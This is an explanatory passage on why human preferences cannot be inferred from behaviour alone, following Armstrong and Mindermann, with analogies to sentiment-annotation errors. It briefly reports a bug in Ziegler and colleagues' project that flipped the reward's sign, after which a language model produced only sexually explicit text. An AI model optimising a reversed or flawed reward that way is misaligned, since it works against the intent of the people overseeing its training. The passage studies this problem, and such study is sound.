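A rational person therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational person with the opposite values. Watching Mara book a thousand more hotels wouldn't show which she is, because both explanations predict the same bookings. But a program that accepted the wrong explanation and tried to help her would pick the noisiest room available.

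A bug in the project by Ziegler and colleagues reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural. The model still wrote fluently, but it soon produced only sexually explicit text, which annotators had been told to rate very low.

#### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. This measure does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, because adding two minus signs makes the program only slightly longer.

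Choosing the simplest explanation can also mean choosing one that nobody would accept. Any correct combination of planner and reward can be used to calculate the person's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The explanation "Mara follows this policy whatever she values" adds almost nothing to a description of the policy, so it is about as simple as possible. The same is true of the explanation that Mara always does exactly what she wants and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation needs more information because it has to include how strongly each of her biases affects each decision.

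The mathematical part of this argument holds for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account must be more complex, citing evidence of how varied and detailed human biases are.

Treating every annotator's label as correct in sentiment analysis is much like assuming that Mara never makes a mistake. The assumption that annotators make no errors is the simplest explanation of their labels, and it fits them perfectly.

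#### Adding assumptions or other data

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to infer people's preferences, a program needs some normative assumptions that it could not have learned from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a sensible decision. They do not conclude that preferences are unknowable, and researchers have proposed several such assumptions.

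A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they value more and make most of their mistakes when the options are close in value. This rules out the anti-rational Mara and works well for random slips. The reward model of Ziegler and colleagues is based on the same assumption, since its formula gives higher-scoring texts a greater chance of being chosen. However, systematic mistakes then count as preferences. When annotators repeatedly favoured copied sentences, their choices could only count as evidence that copying was valuable.

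Other researchers include biases in the model, such as impatience or a failure to plan far ahead, and estimate their strength together with the person's preferences. This is an improvement if the model includes the right biases. A sentiment project could similarly estimate how much each annotator relies on keywords, but only if someone had thought of that habit beforehand.

A more ambitious proposal treats apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention. For example, an annotator who skims reviews may be saving effort. Armstrong and Mindermann think the proposal would be extremely difficult to apply in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

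A more practical solution is to use data from situations where the goal is already known. By comparing people's behavior with that goal, a program can learn what mistakes they make and allow for them elsewhere. A sentiment project could likewise measure annotators' errors on reviews whose writers had reported their attitudes, then use those errors to correct labels on other reviews, provided the annotators make the same kinds of mistakes on both.

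Asking Mara what she wants would also help, but her answer is another piece of behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she knows her own preferences and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions. This is a serious problem for broad questions about how someone wants to live, but a much smaller one for asking whether a guest liked a hotel.

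People infer each other's preferences every day, which might seem to contradict this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they already share assumptions about what others want. Those assumptions rule out absurd explanations, such as that Mara secretly loves noise, but they do not decide every case. Mara's friends might disagree about whether she returns to the same hotel because she likes it or because she has never bothered to look for another, and they could not tell from her bookings.

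Sentiment labels have a similar ambiguity, because each one depends on both the text and the annotator. If every text's sentiment and every annotator's way of reporting it were reversed, the labels would stay the same, as in the mirror-image solution of the Dawid–Skene method. But annotators, unlike Mara, are trying to report a particular quantity that someone has described to them, so it is reasonable to assume they are usually right about a plain complaint or an ordinary compliment. This is a much weaker reason to trust them on sarcasm, because most may follow the instructions carefully and still misread the author.
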